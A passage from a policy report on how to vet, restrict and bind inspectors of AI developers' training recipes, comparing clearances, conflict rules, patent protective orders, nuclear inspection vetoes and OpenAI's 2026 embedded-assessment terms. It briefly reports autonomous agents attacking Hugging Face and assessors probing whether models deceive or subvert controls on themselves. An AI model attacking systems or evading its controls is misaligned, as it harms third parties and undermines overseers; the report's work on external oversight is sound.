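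Applicants for SC have normally lived in Britain for about five years, and applicants for DV for about ten. They do not generally need British citizenship, although departments reserve some sensitive posts for nationals. A foreign researcher who settled in London could qualify in time, while one in San Francisco would first have to become a US citizen. UK Security Vetting has aimed to complete SC in about 25 working days and DV in about 95, though it fell well short of these targets during a backlog in 2021 and 2022.

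### What a clearance misses

A clearance would still give a developer some protection, because a foreign intelligence service would find it harder to place someone on an inspection team or blackmail someone already there. Under the American guidelines, past mishandling of a company's proprietary information is also a warning sign, so an applicant who once took files from an employer could be denied clearance.

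Suppose, though, that an applicant has no debts, no foreign contacts, a spotless record and a standing offer from Developer B at three times an inspector's salary. An adjudicator would see no problem. The guideline on outside activities mainly covers foreign interests and work that conflicts with the person's security duties, and a well-paid job at a lawful American company is normally a sign of financial stability. The applicant could get a clearance, inspect Developer A and then resign to join B. The continuous checks generally stop when a person leaves cleared work, so they would end just as B began to benefit from what the former inspector remembers.

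Hurel and colleagues also give screening a limited role. They list security screening of staff as a control against model theft, and clearance-based access tiers as one against weaponisation. For capability reconstruction, the risk closest to a leaked recipe, they list need-to-know approval and contract terms, but no screening of people. They also found that developers still decide on access case by case, with inconsistent expectations about security.

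Non-profit evaluators already do some vetting of their own. METR (2026) runs background and reference checks when it hires, and trains each new employee individually, using mock questioning to practise protecting secrets in conversation. It also warns staff about less obvious slips, such as confirming that they do not have access to a model, or betting on a public prediction market about something they know from work. This training prepares inspectors more directly than a government clearance does for situations in which they might let slip a detail of a training recipe. However, it mainly guards against carelessness and would have little effect on someone who intended to use the information.

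### Checking for conflicts of interest

A conflict-of-interest check starts with the inspector declaring any shares, outside income, family ties and former employers that connect them to an AI developer. Someone independent of the inspection then decides whether each tie matters. Most of the difficulty is in defining these terms.

MIT's policy on conflicts in research defines equity to include stock options, warrants and other contingent interests. Conflict checks on AI inspectors would need a similarly broad definition, because someone who left a developer years ago may still hold options. If the company is private and restricts sales, they may be unable to sell, and then the only remedy is to keep them off the inspection.

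The same policy defines family as a spouse or domestic partner and dependent children. This definition covers a shared household's finances but leaves out a brother who leads a training team at a rival, so an inspection body might reasonably use a broader one. Side work includes consulting, advisory boards, paid talks and research grants. Free computing credits should count as well, since they can be worth a lot to a small organisation.

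Job talks are the most important item in a conflict check for knowledge transfer, and the easiest to leave out. An inspector may have nothing to declare on the first day and hear from a recruiter in the third week, so the check has to include a duty to report new contacts. The declaration should cover applications, interviews and informal offers as well as signed contracts. American federal officials already work under similar rules. A criminal statute bars them from taking part in matters that affect the finances of a company they are negotiating a job with. An ethics rule also covers organisations where a spouse is serving, or seeking to serve, as a director or employee.

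An inspector with a conflict of interest can be given a limited role instead of being excluded. UKRI, the British public research funder, may limit a panellist's access to papers related to the conflict, or ask them to leave the room during the discussion. An inspection team could do much the same, for example by letting a specialist who used to work for a rival check computing records without seeing the reward definitions.

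Disclosure is a good remedy for only some conflicts of interest. An inspector with a tie to the developer under inspection may soften the findings, but readers who know about the tie can discount them accordingly. If the tie is to a rival, the danger is that the training recipe will reach that rival, which disclosure does nothing to prevent. The table applies this distinction to common cases as a suggested scheme, which would need exceptions.

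| Tie | To the inspected developer | To a rival developer |
|---|---|---|
| Shares or options | Sell them or stay off the inspection | Sell them or stay off the inspection |
| Spouse or partner works there | Stay off, or disclose if the job is far removed from AI training | No access to the recipe |
| Former job | Wait a year, then disclose | Tell the developer, and limit access if the job was recent |
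| Paid side work | End it and disclose, or stay off | End it before seeing anything, or stay off |
| Job talks under way | Stay off | Leave the team at once |

An inspector who leaves a team halfway through an inspection has already seen some of the developer's confidential training methods. At that point, only rules about later employment can help protect those methods.

### METR's and Apollo's rules, and a case that tests them

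METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models, have published rules on conflicts of interest that disagree most openly about money. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. It accepts free use of developers' models, which was worth roughly $400,000 during the OpenAI investigation. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) instead says that evaluators should generally receive a fair market price from the companies they assess. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as grants or investments from those companies outside the evaluation contract.

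Apollo has a firmer rule for individual staff than METR. It removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from any evaluation of that company. METR commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing in its reports any that remain. METR's approach also covers non-financial conflicts, but it lets METR keep a conflicted person on a project as long as it discloses the conflict.

The marriage Curi reported between Paul Christiano and a lead investigator of the OpenAI incident is a useful test of both. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, and METR published their report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano also joined its board's Safety and Security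 Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The committee oversees safety practices across OpenAI, so the appointment was closely related to the subject of the investigation.

METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That is true of the appointment, but a conflict check would also need to establish when the talks began, because board seats are rarely arranged within two weeks. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) explains the decision but doesn't say when OpenAI first made contact. If the investigator knew of serious talks before 26 August, METR's policy would have called for mitigation, or at least disclosure in the report. If the talks started later, there was nothing yet to declare about the board seat. Christiano had also led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so a check in July should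 have covered whether the household still held any OpenAI equity. None of these accounts suggests that it did.

Apollo's published rule might not have covered the case, because it applies to a person's financial interest in the company, and a spouse's possible seat on a non-profit board is not obviously a financial interest. The federal ethics rule would have fit better, because it covers a spouse who is "seeking to serve" as a director. It would have required an official in the investigator's position to step aside, or get permission to continue, if a reasonable person would question their impartiality.

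The direction of any bias is unclear. Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by what they can verify. Someone married to a critic of the industry might be harsher on OpenAI. A conflict rule should apply whichever way the bias might run, because readers cannot measure its effect.

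The marriage will matter more for future recipe inspections than it did in August. METR has also carried out assessments with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If the same investigator inspected Anthropic's training next year, they would learn Anthropic's secrets while married to someone who helps oversee OpenAI. That need not lead to a leak, but Anthropic would have good reason to object.

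Christiano's arrangement at the US government's AI centre would be a sensible example to follow. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano, a senior technical adviser at the centre, will step back from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Stepping back from all evaluations protects OpenAI's rivals. METR could apply something similar fairly easily, because it already lets only the researchers on an evaluation see a non-public model's output and uses a codename to hide the developer's identity from everyone else.

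Checks on individuals do not address pressures on a whole organisation. In its OpenAI report, METR acknowledged that its reluctance to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future influenced judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but replacing one of the investigators would not have solved the problem.

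### How patent courts admit outside experts

American patent courts have long had to let outsiders read a company's most valuable secrets. If one software company accuses another of infringing a patent, the accuser's expert usually has to read the other company's source code. That expert may work in the same industry and know the accuser's engineers. The federal court for the Northern District of California, which includes Silicon Valley, publishes a model protective order for such cases, limiting who may see confidential material and what they may do with it.

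Under the model order, the side that wants to use an expert first names that person to the code's owner. It supplies the expert's CV and lists the expert's current employer, everyone who has paid the expert for work in the field over several years, and recent cases in which the expert testified. The owner then has a fixed period, usually one or two weeks, to object in writing with detailed reasons. If it does not object in time, the expert may see the code.

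If the owner objects, the two sides have to discuss the objection. If they cannot agree, the side that hired the expert can ask the judge for permission. The owner then has to prove that the risk of harm, even with the proposed safeguards, outweighs the other side's need for this expert. This burden of proof is probably the most useful part of the procedure for AI inspections, because general unease about someone is not enough to exclude them.

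The order's definition of an expert also covers what security clearances miss. It excludes past and current employees of a party or of a party's competitor, and anyone expected, at the time of hiring, to become one. Because so few AI experts are available, an inspection scheme would do better to borrow only the rule about future jobs and consider past jobs case by case.

Experts read the code in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection, and may print only limited portions. Anyone who has seen the most sensitive technical material may not help draft or amend patent claims in the same field until two years after the case ends. Otherwise they could write claims to cover products they had learned about in confidence.

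In *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), the federal appeals court for patents set a test for whether such a bar is justified. Island Intellectual Property had sued the bank, and the trial court had exempted Island's lead lawyer from the bar. Deutsche Bank objected, and the appeals court told the trial court to reconsider under the new test. Whoever wants a bar must show that what triggers it, which activities it forbids, how long it lasts and what subjects it covers all reasonably reflect the risk. A lawyer can escape it by showing that their patent work is unlikely to involve competitive decisions on the same subject, and that the harm to their client from losing them outweighs the harm from accidental use of the secrets.

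The court accepted an earlier court's observation that even well-intentioned people find it very hard to put information out of their minds once they have learned it. It also said that financial data would not normally justify a patent bar, but that unpublished technology under development might. By the same reasoning, an inspector who had seen only the dates and computing use of training runs should face lighter restrictions than one who had read the record of failed experiments.

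The comparison has limits. A patent application names the people involved, so a breach of the bar leaves evidence, but a former inspector's advice in a planning meeting at Developer B would leave almost none. Patent experts also answer to a judge who is already hearing the case and can punish them for contempt, whereas an AI inspection might have no court overseeing it unless a law provided for one.

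### States that refuse inspectors

States have a stronger right to object to international inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard safeguards agreement, the agency proposes each inspector by name and gives their qualifications and nationality. The state has 30 days to accept or refuse, and it can withdraw its acceptance later, without having to prove anything in either case. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the agency's director can refer the matter to its board, which is a political body and may do little.

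Iran has used its right to object to IAEA inspectors several times. In 2007 it barred 38 inspectors after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several more, including specialists in uranium enrichment. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said this had removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. He accepted that Iran's safeguards agreement formally allowed the step but condemned the way Iran had used it. Iran could still say it was cooperating because inspections continued, but they no longer included the people best able to notice a small irregularity at an enrichment plant.

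The Chemical Weapons Convention has better protections. States receive a list of inspectors in advance and have 30 days to refuse any of them. They can also object later, but once a state has been notified of an inspection, it may not remove anyone from that inspection's team. Each state must accept enough inspectors to allow rotation, and the head of the inspecting organisation can refer obstructive refusals to its executive council.

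States can obstruct an inspection without formally objecting to an inspector. From 2021, Syria refused to issue a visa to the lead technical expert of a team checking its chemical weapons declaration. The organisation would not send the team without its expert, so the visits stopped for almost two years, until a smaller team went in January 2023. A developer could get a similar result by taking weeks to approve one inspector's building pass or computer account.

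An objection to an inspector can have merit even when the objector is hiding something. In late 1997 Iraq accused American members of the UN weapons inspection team of spying and ordered them to leave. Iraq had no right to choose its inspectors and had concealed weapons programmes from them for years, but in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover for eavesdropping. An AI developer that suspects an inspector of working for someone else may also be right, which is a good reason to let it object and to have someone other than the developer judge the evidence.

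### Who should hold the veto over AI inspectors

Outside assessment is still mostly voluntary, so developers can turn away any assessor. OpenAI's terms for outside assessors in late 2026, for instance, give it approval over their staff. An unrestricted veto would be much more damaging in a compulsory inspection. Suppose that a country has 20 people who can read reinforcement-learning logs well. If eight have ties to the developer and five others have recent ties to its rivals, seven are left. A developer that could refuse three of those seven without giving reasons would have a strong influence over who inspected it, and it would naturally refuse the most thorough inspectors.

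Developers should have a say in who inspects them. They may know something the inspecting body does not, for example that a proposed inspector applied to a rival last month or left a previous employer after a dispute over copied files. A developer that fears for its secrets will also probably share less, even if the law requires it to cooperate.

It is probably best to let the developer object to an inspector and have an independent body decide. That body should not be the one that chose the inspector, because it would be judging its own choice. The decision could go to a specialist judge or to the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A developer with an unlimited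 veto could do the same by refusing inspectors until it got one it liked.

Most objections could be settled before any inspection starts. The inspecting body would publish a roster of vetted people, and each developer would have perhaps two weeks to object to anyone on it. After that, the developer could object only to something new, such as a job offer or a marriage. It could not remove a specialist just as an awkward case began, which the chemical weapons rules also prevent.

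The law should list the grounds on which a developer may object to an inspector: a financial interest, a close family tie, job talks with a rival, or a past breach of confidence. It should exclude the inspector's earlier criticism of the developer and, unless there is a specific security reason, their nationality. As in the patent courts, the developer should have to prove that the risk outweighs the need for that person. To do this, it would need a summary of the inspector's ties, but not their clearance file or bank statements, which would give the company too much power over someone sent to examine it.

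A dispute over one inspector should not stop the inspection. The rest of the team would start work, and the developer would have to preserve every log and configuration file from the day it received notice. Otherwise it could use a two-week dispute to alter or delete records. The deciding body should also publish how often each developer objects and how often it wins, since a company that challenges every reinforcement-learning specialist might be trying to keep that expertise out of its inspections.

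When a developer's fair objection succeeds against the only expert on the roster with the right skills, the inspecting body could borrow a specialist from another country's institute, or give the conflicted expert a narrow set of records that contains little of value to a rival. If neither is possible, the finding should state that the team could not determine whether the developer used agentic reinforcement learning, so that a successful objection does not give the developer a clean result.

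## The terms OpenAI set for outside assessors in late 2026

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI was free to refuse them access, so it had most of the bargaining power. The agreements are therefore good evidence of the terms a developer will accept voluntarily.

### The September promises

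OpenAI had promised more two months earlier. Over the summer its autonomous agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and METR and Redwood Research had investigated the attack in August. As the details came out, Anthropic said it would let independent evaluators work inside the company. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators that month.

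Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that the promises were part of a wider call by company leaders to pace the development of the most advanced AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. The case for letting outsiders in was strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and it could not show whether a company had followed a rule about training recipes.

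OpenAI published principles for outside assessments on 22 September. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants assessors to examine "safety claims", which are specific assertions about a model that evidence can test. Each claim should state its conditions and limits. A "safety case" combines several claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the case, whether staff followed its conditions, and whether the training methods rewarded deception or getting around restrictions.

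This format would suit a recipe inspection quite well. An inspector could test a claim such as "We did not use agentic reinforcement learning to train this model" against evidence without learning everything the developer knows about training. But the developer chooses the wording, and a claim about "this model" doesn't cover any other model the developer trained in a separate run.

OpenAI's principles also let developers request redactions and give them time to fix problems before an assessor publishes. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, because attackers could use the published description. It is harder to justify for a forbidden training method, because the developer could use the time to finish the run.

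### The four assignments

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the work as independent evaluation of alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The four assignments differ considerably in how much of a training recipe they expose.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They may also read selected tests, safety case documents and a large number of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs.

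Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether training gives models a reason to do so. For the first stage, OpenAI offered selected models and checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), relevant training data, and records of changes staff made to the training. Mowshowitz quotes these details from OpenAI's announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

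METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, monitoring records and the sessions in which the model attempted its tasks. Anyone who reads enough of those sessions could probably tell whether the run used agentic reinforcement learning, but they could not say anything about OpenAI's other runs.

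Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may also be the assignment, of the four, that puts a developer's secrets at most risk, because debugging reveals what went wrong in training and how the team fixed it.

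### Who may work on site, and where they may go next

Before the pilot, OpenAI must review and approve each staff member Transluce wants to embed. It can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. These grounds are sensible and resemble those a law might list, but naming them does not in itself limit OpenAI's power to refuse someone. Transluce mentions no independent body that would hear an appeal about a particular person. Disagreements over "access, redactions, or other conditions" go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

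Neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes the most obvious reason to please the company, but only for that work. OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to carry out a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. An assessor hoping to do the later assessment has some reason to be tactful during the pilot.

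OpenAI's protocols for the assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Neither Transluce's announcement nor NPR's report specifies how long the cooling-off periods last, whom they bind or which employers they cover. The protection depends almost entirely on those details, because a bar only on jobs at OpenAI would let assessors take what they learned to Anthropic, while a bar only on jobs at rivals would not stop them from going easy on OpenAI in the hope of being hired there.

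A contract between OpenAI and an assessor's employer does not normally bind an employee who resigns, unless the employee has made a separate promise. A cooling-off period that starts on the assessor's last day on site gives less protection than its length suggests if the assessor last saw anything important three months earlier.

A rule about individual job moves would miss some risks, as two of the four organisations illustrate. METR published an assessment of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development on 5 November, eleven days before OpenAI announced its pilots. If the same METR researchers worked on both, they would know something about the internal research of two direct competitors without changing jobs. METR could reduce this risk by using separate teams if it had enough qualified people.

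An assessor's staff could also end up working for a rival developer through an acquisition. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. If a rival developer bought Goodfire next year, it would gain the people who had debugged OpenAI's training without any of them resigning. A well-drafted cooling-off clause would therefore cover a change in an assessor's ownership as well as a resignation.

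### What assessors may take away and publish

The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI supplies the devices, at least for Transluce. Its other controls apply to conversations and publication.

Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, NPR reports. They also cannot publish what they learn in conversation unless they can establish it independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

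A fair argument for attestation is that an engineer's casual remark may be mistaken, or may describe a plan the team later dropped, so a published report should not rest on it. But the rule also gives OpenAI influence over the evidence that is hardest to obtain elsewhere. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that the team trained an agent in a run that does not appear in the records. The assessor could not easily confirm this independently, and if OpenAI declined to attest to it, the public would learn only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something.

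OpenAI sees each report before publication and may request redactions. Apollo says that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce describes a right to request redaction of intellectual property "and other non-public information", a very broad phrase because almost everything an embedded assessor sees is non-public. Transluce keeps editorial control and may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

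The most serious restriction for a rule about training applies to internal models. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but the agreement bars it from publishing any results about such models. OpenAI understandably wants to keep unreleased products secret. However, a developer could break a ban on autonomous agents by building one solely for its own use, and an assessor under these terms could see the evidence and be unable to tell the public.

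Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, and can take concerns to it directly. This safeguard stops OpenAI's managers from keeping bad news from the people who oversee them. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance and would not be a substitute for a regulator. Paul Christiano, a committee member, is married to one of the investigators and would need to step aside from any report or dispute involving that investigator.

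Assessors have the right to describe these limits, which partly makes up for them. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo calls its version of this right "meta-transparency". A statement such as "we asked for the reward definitions and did not get them" reveals no trade secrets to rivals, but it helps readers a good deal in judging how far to trust a clean result.

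### The dispute over employee-level access

Critics soon compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that someone who may speak only to approved colleagues is hardly treated as an employee.

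Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak may well have a grievance but also knows the subject first-hand, having been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident.

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and its choice of partners, and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI had presented the pilots as fulfilling different commitments, under the White House Accord, and had not mentioned the promise of 12 September. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was retreating, but hoped the pilots would lead to something better.

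The assessors largely agree with the critics on the facts. Transluce wrote in its own announcement that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Apollo complained less than three weeks after the announcement, so it at least feels free to criticise OpenAI in public while it still needs the company's cooperation.

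Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims under review. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and share what it learns.

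The critics are right that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised, but that doesn't make employee-level access the right standard for every inspection. Slack is probably where an outsider would learn the most about a developer's failed experiments and future plans, so six people with unrestricted access for four months could leave knowing much of its training recipe. An inspector checking for agentic reinforcement learning would need complete records of training runs and would have to be free to question anyone who worked on them. Beyond that, searching Slack for particular runs or datasets might be enough, if the inspector chose the search terms.

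OpenAI's terms are narrower than this where an inspector most needs broad access. Even a careful inspector who sees only part of one model's training cannot say what the company did elsewhere. Narrow access protects secrets, but it can be so narrow that the public learns little more than if the company had refused the inspection.

### How the terms compare with the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

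OpenAI's statement that there are no standards is only partly fair. On 18 September, two months before OpenAI's announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Transluce chief executive Jacob Steinhardt, and a member of METR's policy staff. The letter is specific enough to compare with the pilots, though it is not a technical standard and binds nobody.

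| Condition in the letter | Terms in the OpenAI pilots |
|---|---|
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Candid one-to-one talks with relevant staff | Apollo may talk freely only to approved employees |
| A time-limited redaction process, restricted to critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security | OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact any non-public information |
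| Public release of findings and evidence | Transluce may publish nothing on internal-only models |
| Prompt, unfiltered contact with the board | Transluce can go to the board's safety committee, which gets its full findings |
| Openness about the terms and the access given | Transluce and Apollo may describe their limits |
| No payment that depends on the findings | Transluce takes no payment |

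The pilots do well on the conditions that require OpenAI to give up little secrecy and poorly on those that would require it to give up more. The letter also asks for protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Transluce is reasonably well protected because it doesn't take OpenAI's money, but OpenAI could still decline to invite it back.

The letter's conditions are weaker on the evaluators themselves than on their access. It calls for evaluators that developers do not own or govern, that have no other significant commercial business with developers, and that disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. But none of its five conditions sets a cooling-off period or addresses whether an assessor may later work for the developer or a competitor. The signatories were mainly worried that companies would interfere with evaluators, which may explain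 why they paid less attention to the risk that an evaluator would take a company's secrets elsewhere.

Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a fuller standard from the same Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In an invented example, the company under evaluation offers an evaluator a job at four times his salary, and he worries that a critical report would lose him both the job and any future invitation. Bak-Coleman also finds that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator.

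OpenAI's conflict disclosures could close the standard's gap on pending job offers by requiring assessors to report each new approach from an AI company, including OpenAI. The gap does not prove that anyone has used it.

### Leaks, later jobs and lenient findings

OpenAI's terms protect best against disclosure. An assessor who works on site, uses the company's equipment, and submits each report for redaction has few chances to reveal a secret by accident. An assessor could still leak one deliberately, but OpenAI will have had a chance to screen them beforehand.

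The main protections against knowledge transfer are narrow access during the pilot and the cooling-off period after it. The cooling-off clause does not restrict assessors from moving between developers unless it also covers work for other clients. METR's sessions from the largest run and Goodfire's debugging seem to carry the most risk, so it would be reasonable to restrict the researchers involved for longer than a Transluce employee who reviewed only a set of tests.

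Some of the terms reduce the risk that assessors will soften their findings, while others increase it. Transluce has editorial control and receives no fee, and OpenAI has promised Apollo not to demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides how much more they may see and will help decide whether they return in 2027.

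## Confidentiality duties and the right to report danger

The assessors at OpenAI have to keep its secrets because they or their employers signed contracts. Government inspectors would also have duties under statute, which apply from the first day whether or not they sign anything.

### Statutes for officials, contracts for everyone else

In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets they learned through their work, unless another law authorises the disclosure. The Act does little to prevent knowledge transfer, because it forbids disclosing a secret but not using one. Its wording also seems to cover only people who are still officials when they disclose. It generally does not cover private specialists whom an agency brings in.

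EU law is stricter. Officials keep their duty of professional secrecy after they leave, and Article 78 of the AI Act extends confidentiality to everyone involved in applying the Act, which would include outside experts. Britain's institute has no statute of its own, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly protects information on subjects such as defence, intelligence and international relations. A commercial training recipe would often fall outside that Act, so the institute's staff owe their duty of confidentiality mostly under civil service rules and agreements with developers.

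Contracts can fill some of these gaps, since they can forbid use as well as disclosure and can last beyond the job. An employer's contract does not normally bind staff who leave, so each inspector should also sign personally. The more serious drawback is that the side with more bargaining power writes the exceptions. A legislature can give officials the right to report a danger, but an evaluator has to negotiate that right with the company it might report.

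### What an inspector's agreement needs

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with organisations that test models before release. The excerpts predate the embedded assessments by a year and concern a different kind of work, but they are a useful guide to what a developer wants from a non-disclosure agreement.

Any such agreement has to define what is confidential. OpenAI's definition covers information about its technology, research, finances and customers that the assessor obtains during the work, even if nobody deliberately handed it over. That is reasonable for embedded inspectors, who will overhear things. But the definition also covers the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. In a compulsory inspection, inspectors would therefore need the developer's permission to deliver their finding,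 and the public could not learn what limits they worked under. OpenAI has since let Apollo Research describe its conditions publicly.

The definition excludes information that is already public, that the assessor rightfully received from someone else, or that the assessor can demonstrate they already had. Inspectors may have to prove what they already knew, so they should write a short, dated record of it before they start. Someone who already knew that gradual data schedules work well could then show that the idea did not come from the developer.

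The permitted-use clause is the most effective clause against knowledge transfer. OpenAI lets assessors use its information only to perform services for OpenAI. Such a restriction applies even when a former inspector steers a new employer away from a failed method without explaining why. For a public inspection, the permitted purpose should instead be checking compliance with the rule and reporting to the authority, because the inspector is not providing a service to the developer.

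OpenAI's excerpts leave notes and devices to the assessor's reasonable judgement. A recipe inspection needs more specific rules, such as requiring inspectors to use the developer's laptops, banning phones from the room, and banning AI note-taking tools that send text elsewhere. Notes should stay in the building, but the developer should not be able to read them, since they would reveal what the inspector suspects. Storing them on an encrypted drive would keep them private, and a sealed copy at the public authority would preserve them if the developer lost the drive.

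One of the excerpts ends the duty of confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. The exception probably covers most of a training recipe, and a failed experiment could remain secret indefinitely. Developers have good reason to want the exception, because they could lose legal protection once a fixed end date passes. But inspectors then never know when they are free to discuss something. One compromise would let them ask the developer, after two years, whether a particular item is still secret, and discuss it if they get no reply within a month.

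When the inspection ends, the inspector should return or delete everything and sign a statement confirming it. But California requires registered auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, and nobody can recheck a finding without its records. The public authority could hold the evidence under seal, which would keep it out of an audit firm's ordinary files, though California would have to accept this as meeting the auditor's duty to keep evidence.

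OpenAI's contract excerpts also permit disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the assessor tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. A voluntary warning to a regulator would not qualify. The excerpts contain no separate exception for reporting danger, although the full contracts may have one.

### How a loose clause on memory undoes the rest

Technology companies sometimes add a "residuals clause" to their confidentiality agreements, which lets the recipient use whatever its staff retain in unaided memory. The argument for it is that engineers who have seen a partner's plans cannot prove they have forgotten them. OpenAI's published excerpts have no such clause, and an inspector's agreement should not have one either.

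The invented inspector from the start of this report remembered that rewarding each intermediate step had taught Developer A's model to pad its work. Under a ban on use, the inspector would breach the agreement by applying that result at Developer B. A residuals clause would permit it, even though the result would still count as confidential, because the inspector remembered it without taking notes. Strict rules on notes would make the problem worse, since inspectors would have to memorise more. The rules on duration and return would not help, because the inspector has no documents to return and already has permission to use the result. Developer A would also struggle to sue for theft of a trade secret, which normally requires use without consent, because it gave consent in its own contract.

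Banning inspectors from using anything they learned would be unfair and probably unenforceable. Courts usually let people take their general skills and experience to a new job, and few specialists would agree to inspect a developer if it meant they could never work in their field again. A better clause would let them use general skills, such as reading reinforcement-learning logs or recognising when a model has learned to cheat a reward. It would forbid them to use any non-public result, setting, sequence or failure specific to the developer, even if they remembered it without trying.

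Some cases will still be unclear. If an inspector comes away with a general suspicion of step-by-step rewards, that could count as either professional skill or confidential information. It would help if former inspectors could ask an independent body for a confidential ruling before they start a project.

### METR's internal practice

Most of these clauses assume the inspector makes a deliberate choice. METR's own rules, which it described in February 2026, mainly address accidental leaks through conversation and computer systems. METR sorts information by sensitivity into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". The levels cover its relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding as well as access to unreleased models. Each level appears as a prefix on documents and Slack channels, so staff don't have to remember what is secret.

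METR gives unreleased models animal codenames such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they call its developer the "playful-panda lab". For each evaluation, METR makes a copy of its analysis code that only the people working on that evaluation can open.

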